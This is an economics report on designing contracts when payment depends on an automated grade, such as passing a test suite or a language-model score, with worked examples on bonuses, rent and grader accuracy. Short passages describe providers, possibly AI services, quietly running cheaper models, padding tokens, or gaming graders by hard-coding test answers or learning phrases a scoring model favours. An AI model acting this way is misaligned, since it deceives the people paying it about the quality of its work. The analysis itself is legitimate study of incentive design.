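# Contracts for hidden ability and hidden effort when quality is scored by an automated grader

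## The contracting problem when payment can depend only on a grade

Contract theory is the branch of economics that studies how one party can get useful work from another by setting in advance what it will pay for. The principal offers the contract and enjoys the result, while the agent does the work and bears its cost. According to *Contract Theory* (2016), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for the economics prize shared by Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström, the problem arises only when the parties' interests conflict and observation is imperfect. An employee who always acted in both sides' interest could be paid a fixed salary, and an insurer who could see every careless act could cover only true accidents.

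Automated grading gives this old problem a new form. A software company might post bugs online and pay outsiders to fix them. It has no time to read every patch, so it runs a test suite and pays if the tests pass. Or a website might buy posts from freelance writers and pay according to a score from a language model. The buyer wants a program that works or a post worth reading, but pays for passed tests or a high score. In this report, the buyer is the platform and whoever does the work is the provider, which may be a person, a firm or an AI service. "Provider" is a safer word than "agent" because AI services are now often called agents.

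### What the platform cannot see

Effort is anything that makes good work more likely but uses the provider's time, money or other resources. A programmer, for example, can trace a bug to its cause or just patch the symptom. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) describes the equivalent choices for an AI service: the provider picks which language model to run and how many tokens (the word fragments that such models read and write) to use on the task. The customer sees neither choice. Economists call this problem of hidden effort moral hazard. Charging by the token doesn't help much, because the provider then gains from padding its answers and from quietly running a cheaper model.

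A provider's type is what it privately knows about its ability or costs before it signs a contract. Guruganesh, Schneider and Wang (2020), in *Contracts under Moral Hazard and Adverse Selection*, use a simple version in which all types have the same effort levels at the same costs and differ only in how much good each level does. Hidden type causes adverse selection, in which the terms on offer attract the wrong mix of providers. A website that pays 50 for any post will attract many writers whose posts are worth 10 and few whose posts are worth 200. Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed*, point out that a newly launched AI service raises the same worry, because the public has little experience of it and benchmark scores are an unreliable predictor of performance on real jobs.

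A provider's type is already fixed when the contract is offered, so a payment rule can't change it and can only sort providers or deter some of them from accepting. The rule can change effort, which providers choose afterwards.

The true quality of the work is whatever determines its value to the platform, such as whether the patch fixes the bug without breaking something else, or whether the post is accurate and readers are glad they read it. In the simplest case, work is either good or bad. The platform may learn which only months later, or never, so the contract can't depend on true quality. When payment is due, the platform has only the grade, which is the output of an automated grader such as the test suite or the language model. Payment can therefore depend only on the grade, unless the platform buys a second check.

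Two numbers describe a grader that only passes or fails work. The true-pass rate, $s$, is the chance that it passes good work, and the false-pass rate, $f$, is the chance that it passes bad work. A perfect grader has $s = 1$ and $f = 0$. A grader whose grades don't depend on the work has $s = f$, so its grades are useless as a basis for payment.

When a grader uses a longer scale, say one to five, paying more for higher grades makes sense only under a further condition. The ratio of a grade's probability when the provider makes an effort to its probability when the provider doesn't must rise all the way up the scale. This is the monotone likelihood ratio condition, and it means that a higher grade is always stronger evidence of effort. The condition can fail if, for example, a model that scores posts overrates florid prose, so that a four is three times as likely with effort as without it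 but a five is only twice as likely. A four is then the best evidence of effort, and a rule that pays the most for a five gives its largest payment for weaker evidence.

### The order of events

The interaction runs as follows.

1. The platform commits itself to a contract, which lists a payment for every possible grade. It may instead offer a menu, a set of contracts from which the provider picks, revealing something about its type as it does so.
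2. The provider, who knows its own type, accepts a contract or walks away.
3. The provider chooses how much effort to make, works unseen and pays its own costs.
4. The grader scores the result.
5. The platform pays whatever the contract lists for that grade.

Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024) model the purchase of machine-written text this way in *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts*. The buyer announces a payment for each quality score and sends a prompt; the seller privately selects a model and generates a response; an automated evaluator scores it and the buyer pays. The evaluator could be a pass-or-fail test for code, or another language model for prose. They assume that both sides know how often each model earns each score, since they can learn this from past data, but that only the seller knows the running costs.

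The platform commits to a payment schedule before the provider acts and cannot change it after seeing the work. The schedule is the platform's only influence over the provider, so the platform has to work out beforehand how a self-interested provider will respond. If the provider is indifferent between two levels of effort, the usual convention is that it picks the one the platform prefers. Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2024) justify this in *Algorithmic Contract Theory* by noting that a tiny change to the payments would make the provider strictly prefer that level.

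The sequence above also happens only once, which is a simplification because commercial AI services tend to run indefinitely or let either side leave at any time. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (2026) gives an example in which the freedom to leave removes the provider's incentive. The client quits after the first failure, when the payment due is always zero, so a provider who expects this has no reason to run the more expensive model.

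### Two constraints

A contract must meet two conditions to do what the platform intends. Let $g$ be the grade, $t(g)$ the payment for that grade, $e$ the effort the platform wants, $c(e)$ the provider's cost of that effort, and $u_0$ what the provider could earn elsewhere.

The participation constraint requires that the provider, making the intended effort, expects to come out at least as well as it would by refusing:

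$$E[t(g) \mid e] - c(e) \ge u_0$$

The incentive constraint requires that no other level of effort $e'$ would leave the provider better off:

$$E[t(g) \mid e] - c(e) \ge E[t(g) \mid e'] - c(e')$$

A contract that satisfies the second line is incentive compatible. With a menu of contracts, incentive compatibility must also cover the choice of contract. This includes the double deviation, in which a provider takes the contract meant for another type and also chooses a different effort from the one intended.

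A contract can easily satisfy the first constraint but not the second, even if it pays more for better results. Dütting and colleagues give an example with three levels of effort, which cost 0, 1 and 2. Zero effort produces a result worth 0. The middle level is equally likely to produce a result worth 1 or 7. The top level produces a result worth 7 with probability 5/6 and a result worth 1 otherwise. After costs, the top level creates the most value on average, 4 against 3 for the middle level. If the contract pays 0, 1 and 3 for results worth 0, 1 and 7, the middle level pays the provider 2 on average, for a profit of 1. The top level pays 8/3, for a profit of only 2/3. The provider therefore chooses the middle level, because moving to the top level costs it 1 more and raises its average pay by only 2/3.

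### A running example

In an invented example, a platform buys a single piece of work. Good work is worth 20 to it and bad work is worth nothing. Effort costs the provider 2 and makes the work good with probability 0.9. Without effort, the work is good with probability 0.5. The provider has no other offer, so $u_0 = 0$.

| | No effort | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of good work | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Expected value to the platform | 10 | 18 |
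| Cost to the provider | 0 | 2 |
| Value minus cost | 10 | 16 |

Effort adds 8 in expected value and costs 2, for a net gain of 6. The first best, 16, is the outcome if the platform could see ability and effort and write them into the contract. The platform would promise to pay 2 if the provider makes the effort and nothing otherwise, so the provider would just break even and the platform would keep 16.

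That contract is unavailable when effort is hidden, and a flat fee is no substitute. A provider guaranteed a fee of 2 has no reason to spend it on effort, so the work is good half the time and the platform ends up with 8. The platform would get 10 by paying nothing, since in this stylised set-up the provider would still do careless work for free.

In theory, the platform can solve this problem by what economists call selling the project to the agent. The provider pays the platform 16 for the job and keeps the full 20 if the work turns out good. With effort, it expects to receive 18, which covers the price and the effort cost of 2, so it breaks even. Without effort, it expects to receive only 10 and so loses 6 on average. The provider therefore works hard, and the platform collects the entire first-best surplus without observing effort. But a provider who makes the effort still has a one in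 ten chance of losing 18. Few freelancers could bear that loss, so hardly any would sign up.

Theorists rule out the trick by assuming either limited liability or risk aversion. Under limited liability, payments cannot be negative, so the platform can withhold a bonus but cannot fine the provider or charge it an entry fee. Saig and colleagues defend this assumption by observing that money flows only from the party that hires to the party that is hired. A risk-averse provider prefers a sure payment to a gamble with the same average, so it wants compensation for uncertain pay. As the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains, the harder such a provider's effort is to observe, the less its pay should depend on measured performance. The running example assumes limited liability and a risk-neutral provider, one that cares only about average pay. Dütting and colleagues make the same assumptions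 by default. If payments are never negative and idling costs nothing, the provider can accept the contract, idle and lose nothing. A contract that makes effort more attractive than idling therefore also satisfies the participation constraint, as long as the provider has no better offer elsewhere.

Limited liability is costly for the platform because a platform that cannot punish failure has to reward success, including some success that is due to luck. A provider's rent is what it earns above its cost because it can hide its effort or ability. If its pay averages 4.5 and its effort costs 2, its rent is 2.5. Hidden ability can also produce rent, for instance when a highly able provider passes for a mediocre one and gets terms designed for a provider with higher costs.

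### When the grade and the quality part

The analysis so far would change little if the platform could pay directly for quality, and much of the theory assumes it can. Zhang and colleagues make payment a function of the value the job actually generates. Sreenivas and Larson give the provider a share of output quality and do not model how quality is measured. Under these contracts, the platform pays more exactly when it has received more.

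When payment depends only on a grade, it can differ from what the work is worth to the platform. In the running example, the platform gains 20 if the work is good but pays a bonus if the grader passes it, so it may pay nothing for good work or the full bonus for bad work. The provider has no stake in quality except through the grade. Its incentive to make an effort depends on the pass-rate gap, which is the chance of a pass with effort minus the chance without it. If the grader passes good work with probability $s$ and bad work with probability $f$, the chance of a pass is $0.9s + 0.1f$ with effort and $0.5s + 0.5f$ without it, so the gap is $0.4(s - f)$. A perfect grader has a gap of 0.4. A grader that passes 90% of good work and 10% of bad work passes the provider 82% of the time with effort and 50% without it, a gap of 0.32. Effort improves the work just as much under this grader, but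 for the same bonus it raises the provider's expected pay by less.

A grade can differ from quality for three reasons, some more harmful than others. The least harmful is random error. A sound patch may fail because a test times out on a slow machine, or a language model may score the same post seven today and eight tomorrow. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) describes how the seller of an AI service may pay for an expensive model and still get a low score. A seller who anticipates this may under-invest. Over a thousand patches, however, random errors roughly cancel.

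Systematic bias doesn't cancel out, because the grader makes the same mistake every time it grades the same kind of work. A test suite with no test for a particular bug will pass every patch that leaves the bug alone, however many times it is run. The same problem arises in customer service. Zendesk, which sells AI systems for answering customers' queries, counts a conversation as a "verified resolution" if the customer asks for nothing more within 72 hours and a language model judges from the text that the request was satisfactorily resolved. Conversations that fail the model's check do not count against the client's allowance. Silence alone would be a biased grade, since people who give up are as silent as people who are satisfied. In criticising looser ways of counting, Zendesk (which has an interest in the comparison) describes a customer who reports a double charge, hears that the system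 will look into it, and steps away until the chat times out and is recorded as resolved. A model that reads the transcript will catch some of these cases, but it cannot tell from the transcript alone whether a promised refund ever arrived.

The last reason is deliberate gaming. A provider who knows how the grader works can aim its effort at the grade, for example by writing a patch that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers, or by learning which phrases the scoring model rates highly. Teachers do something similar when they drill for the test because their pay depends on it. Gaming is a bigger problem than the other two reasons because the set-up so far has treated $s$ and $f$ as fixed properties of the grader, which the platform could estimate once from old work. Once the provider can work on the grade directly, $f$ depends on what the provider does, and an estimate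 from before anyone had a reason to fool the grader will be too low.

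## Paying for hidden effort with a pass-or-fail grade

Suppose for now that the platform knows the provider's type, so only effort is hidden. The grader passes or fails the work, so the platform chooses a payment for a pass and a payment for a fail. It wants the cheapest pair that gets the provider to exert effort.

### The smallest bonus that works

Let $q$ be the chance that the work is good. A pass can come about in two ways: the work is good and the grader rightly passes it, or the work is bad and the grader passes it by mistake. Adding the two gives the pass rate:

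$$P = qs + (1-q)f = f + (s-f)\,q$$

Even hopeless work passes with probability $f$, and each extra point of quality adds only $s - f$ points to the pass rate.

Write $P_1$ for the pass rate with effort, $P_0$ for the pass rate without it, and $\Delta = P_1 - P_0$ for the pass-rate gap. Effort raises the provider's expected pay by $\Delta$ times the difference between the two payments, and the provider works if this is at least the cost of effort, $c$. Only the difference matters. Adding 1 to both payments costs the platform 1 and does nothing for effort, so under limited liability the platform pays zero for a fail. The smallest bonus for a pass that makes a risk-neutral provider work is then

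$$b = \frac{c}{\Delta}$$

The provider collects this bonus with probability $P_1$, so its expected pay is $P_1 c/\Delta$. Subtracting the cost of effort leaves its rent:

$$\frac{P_1 c}{\Delta} - c = \frac{P_0 c}{\Delta}$$

The right-hand side is $P_0$ times the bonus, which is what the provider would earn on average by accepting the contract and making no effort. The provider can always do this, so the platform can't leave it with less.

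In the running example, a perfect grader passes the provider 90% of the time if the provider makes an effort and 50% of the time otherwise. Grader A is worse, passing 90% of good work and 20% of bad work. Its pass rates are $0.2 + 0.7 \times 0.9 = 0.83$ with effort and $0.2 + 0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.55$ without.

| | Effort visible | Perfect grader | Grader A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate with effort | | 0.90 | 0.83 |
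| Pass rate without effort | | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Pass-rate gap | | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Smallest bonus | | 5 | 7.14 |
| Expected pay | 2 | 4.50 | 5.93 |
| Provider's rent | 0 | 2.50 | 3.93 |
| Platform's profit | 16 | 13.50 | 12.07 |

Hidden effort is expensive even with a perfect grader, and grader A adds another 1.43 to the bill.

A platform that overlooks the grader's errors does much worse than that. Suppose it uses grader A but pays a bonus of 5, which would be right for a perfect grader. Effort then raises the provider's expected pay by only $0.28 \times 5 = 1.4$, less than the 2 it costs. The provider therefore idles, passes 55% of the time and collects 2.75 on average. This leaves the platform with 7.25, when it could have had 10 by paying nothing. A bonus of 7 is worse, because the provider still idles and the platform keeps only 6.15. Once the bonus reaches 7.14, the provider makes the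 effort and profit jumps to 12.07. Since the platform can only estimate $s$ and $f$, it has good reason to set the bonus a little high. Compared with a bonus of 7.14, a bonus of 8 reduces profit by 0.71, while one just below 7.14 reduces it by about 6.

The rent also reduces how much the platform must raise pay to match a competing offer. If the provider could earn 3 elsewhere, the contract with grader A would need no change, because it already leaves the provider 3.93. With the perfect grader, the platform would have to raise expected pay from 4.5 to 5.

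### When the platform stops buying effort

The rent itself is a transfer from the platform to the provider, so it doesn't reduce their combined gain of 16 from the work. Harm arises because the platform counts the rent as a cost when it decides whether effort is worth buying.

Let $V$ be the value of good work, which has been 20 so far. Effort raises the chance of good work by 0.4, so it adds $0.4V$ in expected value. A platform that could see effort would pay 2 for it whenever $V$ is at least $2/0.4 = 5$. With a perfect grader the platform has to pay 4.5, so it stops buying effort when $V$ falls below 11.25. With grader A the threshold is 14.8.

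When good work is worth between 5 and those thresholds, effort is worth more than it costs, but the platform still doesn't pay for it. If good work is worth 12, effort adds 4.8 in value at a cost of 2. A platform with a perfect grader would have to pay 4.5, which is just barely worthwhile. A platform with grader A would have to pay 5.93, so it offers no bonus and accepts careless work, and the net gain of 2.8 is lost.

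Limited liability causes all of this. If the platform could fine the provider, it could use grader A to pay 3.21 for a pass and charge 3.93 for a fail. The difference is still 7.14, so the provider still works, but its average pay is now 2. The fine equals the rent in the table. The grader's errors no longer cost the platform anything, because a risk-neutral provider cares only about its average pay. Similarly, Harris and Raviv (1979) found that monitoring a risk-neutral agent's action brings no gain.

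### A provider who dislikes risk

Most freelancers would mind having uncertain pay. Suppose now that the provider is risk-averse and that limited liability no longer applies. The provider's satisfaction is $u(t) - c$, where the utility function $u$ flattens out as pay $t$ rises, so an extra 10 matters less to someone who already has 1,000.

The standard description of the best compromise between steady pay and a reason to work comes from Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*. He let effort vary continuously and allowed both sides to be risk-averse. For a risk-neutral platform that pays on a grade $g$, his condition becomes

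$$\frac{1}{u'(t(g))} = \lambda + \mu\,\frac{f_e(g \mid e)}{f(g \mid e)}$$

where $f(g \mid e)$ is the probability of grade $g$ when the provider makes effort $e$, and $f_e$ is the rate at which that probability changes as effort rises. (This $f$ is a whole distribution of grades, unlike the false-pass rate.) Chade and Swinkels (2021), in *Disentangling Moral Hazard and Adverse Selection*, use this form of pay and allow the signal to differ from the profit that the principal eventually makes, as a grade does.

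On the left, $u'$ is the extra utility the provider gets from one more unit of money, so its reciprocal is the money the platform must spend to give the provider one more unit of utility at that grade. That amount rises with pay, so a larger right-hand side means a larger payment.

The constant $\lambda$ is the multiplier on the participation constraint. It measures how much the platform's bill rises if the provider's alternatives improve by one unit of utility. If $\lambda$ were the only term, the provider would receive the same payment for every grade and the platform would carry all the risk.

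The multiplier $\mu$ measures how much the platform would gain if the incentive constraint were relaxed slightly. Holmstrom proved that $\mu$ is positive whenever effort is unpleasant and tends to improve the outcome, so pay must vary with the grade and the platform can't reach the first best. Even under the best available contract, the platform would like the provider to work harder.

The last term is the likelihood ratio, the proportional change in a grade's probability when effort rises slightly. It is positive for grades that effort makes more likely and negative for those it makes less likely. With only two levels of effort, the term becomes $1 - p_0(g)/p_1(g)$, where $p_1(g)$ and $p_0(g)$ are the grade's probabilities with and without effort.

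Under this rule, a platform that has designed its contract properly already knows that a rational provider will work, so it learns nothing about effort from a fail. It still docks the pay of a provider it believes was unlucky, because the provider would have no reason to work if it didn't expect a fail to reduce its pay. Holmstrom suggested that the rule pays according to how strongly the evidence points to effort, but admitted that this reading isn't quite accurate.

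His own example is a repairman whose effort sets the average time before a machine breaks down again. If the owner could see the effort, the best contract would be a flat fee of 1/4 for an effort of 1. When effort is hidden and the repairman's welfare gets the same weight, the owner pays $(x/2 + 1/4)^2$ for a machine that runs for a time $x$, and effort falls to 1/2. A repairman whose machine breaks down at once still gets 1/16, and one whose machine runs for a very long time is paid a great deal.

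### The price of risk

With square-root utility, $u(t) = \sqrt{t}$, the cost of risk takes a simple form for a pass-or-fail grade. Let $v_P$ and $v_F$ be the provider's utility from the payments for a pass and a fail, and write $P$ for the pass rate with effort. The incentive constraint fixes the distance between the two, and the participation constraint fixes their average:

$$v_P - v_F = \frac{c}{\Delta}, \qquad P v_P + (1-P)v_F = u_0 + c$$

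Pay is the square of utility, and the average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance. A quantity that takes one of two values with probabilities $P$ and $1-P$ has a variance of $P(1-P)$ times the squared distance between them. Expected pay is therefore

$$E[t] = (u_0 + c)^2 + P(1-P)\left(\frac{c}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

The first term is the flat payment that would be enough if effort were visible. The second is the extra expected pay caused by risk.

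Suppose the cost of effort is still 2, now measured in utility, and the provider's alternative is worth 4, the utility of a sure payment of 16. These amounts are on a different scale from the earlier ones, so they shouldn't be compared with a value of 20. If effort were visible, the platform would pay 36. With a perfect grader, risk adds $0.9 \times 0.1 \times 5^2 = 2.25$. With grader A, it adds $0.83 \times 0.17 \times 7.14^2$, or about 7.20, more than three times as much.

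The provider's pay is higher on average, but the increase only makes up for the uncertainty, so the provider is exactly as well off as it would be elsewhere. Rent under limited liability, by contrast, makes the provider better off.

With a perfect grader, the contract pays 42.25 for a pass and 2.25 for a fail. In utility, a pass gives the provider 0.5 more than its average of 6, and a fail gives it 4.5 less. This asymmetry comes from Holmstrom's condition. A diligent provider usually passes, but a careless one often does too, so a pass is weak evidence of effort, with a likelihood term of $1 - 0.5/0.9$, or 0.44. A fail is five times as likely without effort as with it, so its term is $1 - 0.5/0.1 = -4$.

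The square-root formula holds only if the utility after a fail isn't negative, because negative pay has no square root. This requires $u_0$ to be at least $P_0 c/\Delta$, which is also the expression for the rent under limited liability. It equals 2.5 for the perfect grader and 3.93 for grader A. If $u_0$ is lower, the provider gets nothing for a fail and earns a rent again. Azevedo and Wolff (2025), in *Broad Validity of the First-Order Approach in Moral Hazard*, find the same pattern when effort is continuous and pay can't be negative. Considering only small changes in effort, they show that the best contract no longer depends on the outside option once that option is low enough.

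If the platform can impose penalties of any size, the hidden-effort problem can almost disappear. Holmstrom gives an example in which some outcomes are impossible if the agent works as agreed. The principal can attach a severe penalty to those outcomes, and an agent who keeps the agreement never pays it. James Mirrlees showed that something similar can happen even when no outcome is impossible. As Azevedo and Wolff recount, a principal who measures output with normally distributed noise can get arbitrarily close to its full-information payoff by threatening a drastic penalty for very rare, very bad results. A harsher and rarer penalty would improve any such contract, so there is no best one. A platform couldn't enforce such terms against a freelancer anyway, which is a good reason to assume limited liability again.

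### When a higher grade should mean higher pay

Under Holmstrom's condition, pay depends on the likelihood ratio, so it rises with the grade only where the ratio does. With a pass-or-fail grade, a pass earns more than a fail as long as $s$ is greater than $f$, because effort then makes a pass more likely. On a longer scale, the platform needs the monotone likelihood ratio condition for pay to rise with the grade. The model that overrates florid prose violates that condition, so the best contract would pay a risk-averse provider more for a four than for a five.

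Dütting and colleagues give a starker example with a risk-neutral agent. Doing nothing produces a result worth 0. An effort that costs 1 produces a result worth 3 a third of the time and 12 otherwise. An effort that costs 2 produces a result worth 9 a third of the time and 12 otherwise. The best contract pays 6 for a result worth 9 and nothing for a result worth 12. Both efforts are equally likely to produce 12, so paying for it would not favour the costlier effort, but only the costlier effort can produce 9. The average pay for that effort is 2, which just covers its cost.

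Few real buyers would write that contract, partly because a provider with a result worth 12 could spoil it slightly and collect 6. Georgiadis, Ravid and Szentes study an agent with more freedom, who can choose any distribution of output but must work harder to get better ones. Under their assumptions, pay always rises with output.

The monotone likelihood ratio condition doesn't guarantee by itself that pay rises with the grade either. The platform may want a middling level of effort, and a very high grade can be evidence that the provider chose a different level. According to Dütting and colleagues, Grossman and Hart proved in 1983 that pay does rise for a risk-averse agent if there is a further restriction on how effort shifts the distribution of outcomes. Ke and Ryan (2017) write in *Monotonicity of optimal contracts without the first-order approach* that earlier proofs all relied on monotone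 likelihood ratios and on conditions that make it safe to consider only small changes in effort. They give a sufficient condition that doesn't need the second requirement.

### When it is enough to look at small changes in effort

With two levels of effort, the platform only has to ensure that the provider doesn't prefer idling. If the provider can choose any number of hours or tokens, the platform has to rule out infinitely many alternatives. The first-order approach replaces all of those comparisons with the single requirement that the provider not gain by working slightly more or slightly less, which means the slope of its expected utility must be zero at the intended effort. Holmstrom's condition depends on this shortcut. He remarked that the assumption behind it was very hard to verify except in specific problems, and he left the general question open.

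But a zero slope can mark a local peak when the provider would do better at some other level of effort. Suppose that effort $e$ runs from 0 to 1 and costs $2e$, and that the chance of good work is $0.5 + 0.4(3e^2 - 2e^3)$. The end points match the running example, but the first few minutes of work achieve almost nothing, as when a programmer has to understand a codebase before fixing anything in it. With a perfect grader and a bonus of 4, the slope is zero at an effort of about 0.70, and small moves in either direction make the provider worse off. The provider nets 1.85 there but would net 2 by making no effort, so a platform that checked only small changes would wrongly expect an effort of 0.70.

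Rogerson (1985), in *The First-Order Approach to Principal-Agent Problems*, showed that the shortcut is safe if the monotone likelihood ratio condition holds and the distribution function is convex in effort. He also showed that, under both conditions, the best pay never falls as the outcome improves. Convexity means that extra effort lowers the chance of scoring at or below any given grade, but by less and less. For a pass-or-fail grade, this means that each extra hour adds less to the pass rate than the one before. Because the pass rate is $f + (s-f)q$, whether returns diminish depends on the work and not on the grader, provided that $s$ and $f$ stay fixed. The programmer's early hours violate the convexity condition.

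Jewitt (1988), in *Justifying the First-Order Approach to Principal-Agent Problems*, objected that Rogerson's convexity condition was too restrictive even in the basic model. He also objected that Rogerson's pair of conditions doesn't work when the principal observes more than one measure, as when a platform looks at both a test result and a style score. Jewitt supplied other conditions that cover several measures, but according to Azevedo and Wolff, these rule out limited liability, which is a problem for anyone hiring freelancers.

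Azevedo and Wolff find that whether the first-order approach works depends on how good the agent's alternatives are. They consider a manager with $50,000 of assets whose pay can't go below zero and whose output varies around the level of effort with a standard deviation of $20,000. If the manager's outside option is worth no more than receiving nothing, the best contract has a target effort of $177,200 and pays nothing for output under $113,100. The manager is then indifferent between making that effort and giving up almost entirely, and the first-order approach ignores the option of giving up. Once the outside option is worth more than a sure $600, giving up is no longer a concern and the approach works. Their general theorem guarantees that it works for any sufficiently good outside option, given monotone likelihood ratios and some technical conditions. It can still fail when output has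 fat tails, because extreme results are then weak evidence of effort. A grader that occasionally returned wild scores could cause the same problem.

So the shortcut is least reliable where the provider has few alternatives and can't be fined, as in the running example. There the temptation that matters is to do nothing, so the right test compares effort with idling. If the provider chooses from a short list, such as three language models at different prices, the platform doesn't need the shortcut. Dütting and colleagues describe a method, usually credited to Grossman and Hart, that solves one linear program for each item on the list. Each program finds the cheapest non-negative payments that make that item at least as attractive to the provider as every other, or determines that no such payments exist. The platform then chooses the item that leaves it the most profit.

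## What a more accurate grader is worth

So far the platform's grader has been fixed. In practice the platform could often improve it by writing more tests or switching to a stronger language model, and it needs to know how much that is worth. In these models the grade is used only to set the provider's pay, so a better grader is worth whatever it saves on pay. The saving depends on which mistakes the grader makes and on what the provider has to lose.

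### When extra information helps

Suppose the platform already sees a grade $g$ and could also see a second signal $y$, such as the log of the machine that ran the tests. Holmstrom proved that the platform and a risk-averse provider can both gain from using the second signal if and only if it is informative about effort. Economists call this the informativeness principle. The signal is uninformative when

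$$p(g, y \mid e) = p(g \mid e)\, r(y \mid g)$$

Here $r$ doesn't depend on effort, so anyone who knows the grade learns nothing more about effort from $y$.

If $y$ is uninformative, letting pay vary with it only adds risk, for which the platform would have to compensate a risk-averse provider. If $y$ is informative, then at some grade one value of $y$ is stronger evidence of effort than another. The platform can pay slightly more after the first value and slightly less after the second, leaving the provider's average utility at that grade unchanged. If the change is small enough, the added risk costs the platform almost nothing, and the benefit of the stronger incentive to work exceeds that cost. The argument holds however noisy the signal is, provided it costs nothing to collect and use.

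In Holmstrom's repairman example, suppose the machine can also break down because of a component that the repairman doesn't control. If the owner can tell which component failed, the best contract pays the repairman more, for the same running time, when the failure was outside his control. Similarly, a platform should pay more for a failed patch if the log shows that the test machine was faulty.

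The principle applies only when pay can both rise and fall. Chaigneau and Edmans point out that an informative signal may be worthless under limited liability, because a provider who already receives nothing can't be paid less after a bad signal. A test suite that distinguished near misses from hopeless failures would be no use to a platform that pays zero for both.

### Why many graders cannot be ranked

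We can use Holmstrom's result to decide whether a signal is worth having, but not which of two graders is better. Under the standard definition, from the statistician David Blackwell, one grader is more informative than another if the platform could reproduce the second grader's results by adding random errors to the first's. A perfect grader is therefore more informative than grader A, because the platform could reproduce grader A's results by randomly failing one in ten of the good items and passing one in five of the bad ones.

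Grossman and Hart (1983), in *An Analysis of the Principal-Agent Problem*, showed that a grader that is better in this sense never makes incentives more expensive. A platform with the better grader could add the worse grader's extra errors to the scores and pay on the result, so it can't do worse. It can often do better by replacing each random payment with a sure one that the provider likes equally well.

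But many pairs of graders fail Blackwell's test in both directions. Grader B, for example, never passes bad work but passes only 70% of good work. To match B's record on bad work, a platform with grader A would have to overturn every pass, because A passes some bad work, and then no good work would pass. To match A's 90% pass rate for good work, a platform with grader B would have to pass two thirds of the work B fails. B fails all bad work, so two thirds of it would then pass, compared with a fifth under A.

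Kim (1995), in *Efficiency of an Information System in an Agency Model*, found a less demanding test based on each grade's likelihood term, which averages zero over the possible grades when the provider is diligent. Kim proved that a grader makes incentives cheaper if its likelihood terms are a mean-preserving spread of another grader's, meaning that they have the same average but are more dispersed. This test ranks more pairs of graders than Blackwell's because it considers only the intended effort and small departures from it, whereas Blackwell's requires the same random errors to turn one grader's grades into the other's at every level of effort.

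That is also the weakness of Kim's test. A test suite that can easily tell eight hours of work from seven, but can barely tell one hour from none, might do well on Kim's measure even when the real temptation is to do nothing. Larmande (2013), in *Limited liability, the first-order approach, and the ranking of information systems*, shows that when it isn't enough to consider only small changes in effort, the platform may prefer the grader that Kim's criterion ranks lower.

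With only two effort levels, Kim's test is equivalent to Blackwell's, so it can't rank A and B either. The likelihood term under A is 0.34 for a pass and −1.65 for a fail. Under B it is 0.44 for a pass and −0.76 for a fail. Compared with A, B therefore gives stronger evidence of effort after a pass but weaker evidence of idleness after a fail.

Such ties are common. According to *Auditing Policies and Information Systems in Principal-Agent Analysis*, Kim's test can seldom compare the information produced by two auditing policies, though a finer test can often rank them if the curvature of the provider's utility meets a regularity condition. With square-root utility, the extra pay needed to compensate for risk is $c^2$ divided by the variance of the likelihood term, so that variance alone is enough to rank any two graders.

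### False passes and false failures

A and B have the same pass-rate gap, 0.28, and therefore need the same bonus, 7.14. They still cost different amounts.

| | Perfect grader | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-pass rate | 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| False-pass rate | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Pass rate with effort | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Pass rate without effort | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Smallest bonus | 5 | 7.14 | 7.14 |
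| Expected pay, risk-neutral provider with limited liability | 4.50 | 5.93 | 4.50 |
| Extra pay for risk, square-root utility | 2.25 | 7.20 | 11.89 |

Take the risk-neutral provider first. Its expected pay can be written as

$$\frac{P_1 c}{P_1 - P_0} = \frac{c}{1 - P_0/P_1}$$

so the only thing that matters about the grader is the ratio of the two pass rates. If the grader never passes bad work, the pass rates are $0.9s$ and $0.5s$, and $s$ cancels. A grader that failed nine good items in ten would still cost the platform only 4.50 on average, with a bonus of 50 that it rarely had to pay. False failures don't matter here because the platform simply raises the bonus to make up for them. False passes do matter, because they reward the idle provider too and so raise its rent.

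In this setting, a platform that already has grader B gains nothing from knowing quality perfectly. Rereading every failed item would let it find all the good work among them and learn more about effort, but its expected bill would still be 4.50. Larmande similarly finds that, with two outcomes and binding limited liability, the right comparison uses the likelihood ratio only for the high outcome, along with how much effort raises the chance of that outcome.

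The ranking reverses for the risk-averse provider. The platform needs the same difference in utility between a pass and a fail under either grader, but a diligent provider fails 37% of the time under B and only 17% of the time under A. The platform therefore has to pay the provider for bearing more risk under B. A fail under B is also weaker evidence that the provider made no effort, because it is only 1.8 times as likely without effort as with it, compared with 2.6 times under A. This difference matters once the platform can use low pay as a threat.

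This ranking doesn't hold for every risk-averse provider. A fail is rarer under A but has to carry a larger penalty, leaving the provider 5.93 units of utility below its average, compared with 4.50 under B. A freelancer who can tolerate moderate losses but not severe ones might be cheaper to hire under B.

So a platform that buys from a large company, whose luck averages out over thousands of jobs, should worry mostly about the grader passing bad work. If the platform hires freelancers on a salary with deductions for failure, it should worry more about the grader failing good work.

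### Paying for a batch

The platform can also get more out of a mediocre grader by using it on several items before paying. Suppose the provider delivers five items, chooses separately whether to work on each, and gets one bonus if all five pass. If grader A's errors are independent across items, a diligent provider passes all five with probability $0.83^5$, or 0.394, and an idle one with probability $0.55^5$, or 0.050. Effort on all five items costs 10, so the smallest bonus that induces it is $10/0.344$, about 29.1. Expected pay is 11.46, or 2.29 per item, compared with 5.93 when the platform pays for each item separately.

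The provider might try working on only some of the items, but that turns out worse than either extreme.

| Items worked on | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's expected profit | 1.46 | 0.21 | −0.66 | −0.97 | −0.40 | 1.46 |

Each item that the provider works on multiplies its chance of the bonus by $0.83/0.55$, so later items add more than earlier ones, and a provider that has worked on four does better to work on the fifth too. At a bonus of 29.1, the provider is indifferent between working on every item and working on none, so a slightly larger bonus is enough to make it prefer working on all of them.

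For a batch of $n$ items, expected pay per item is

$$\frac{c}{1 - (P_0/P_1)^n}$$

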